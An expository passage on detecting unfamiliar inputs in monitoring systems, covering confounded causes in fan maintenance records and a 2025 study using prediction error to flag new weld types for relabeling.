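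Records of what changed and when can also separate the two causes, if the causes did not always occur together. If some fans got the new microphone but kept their old bearings, their average residual shows the microphone's effect. If every fan got both on the same day, the records cannot separate the two effects. Chang and colleagues have the same problem with the second macaque, whose cells were also handled differently from the first's.

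Inspectors judge a weld by cutting through the seam and examining the cross-section, which destroys the weld and can make verification expensive. Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, therefore use an unfamiliarity score to decide when to collect new labels and update a program that predicts weld quality. Their network converts current and voltage measurements into a sequence of discrete codes and learns to predict each code from the ones before it. They report that the error in these predictions was a better sign of a new type of joint than reconstruction error. Inspectors' labels are still needed to determine whether the unfamiliar welds are bad.

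Hahn and colleagues trained on 48,758 welding cycles from overlapping joints and tested on 104,531 from T-shaped joints, all recorded beforehand. None of these studies reports results from a detector in daily use. Such results would show how often the source changes, how many alarms follow, and whether anyone checks the inputs that are later used as examples of normal data.
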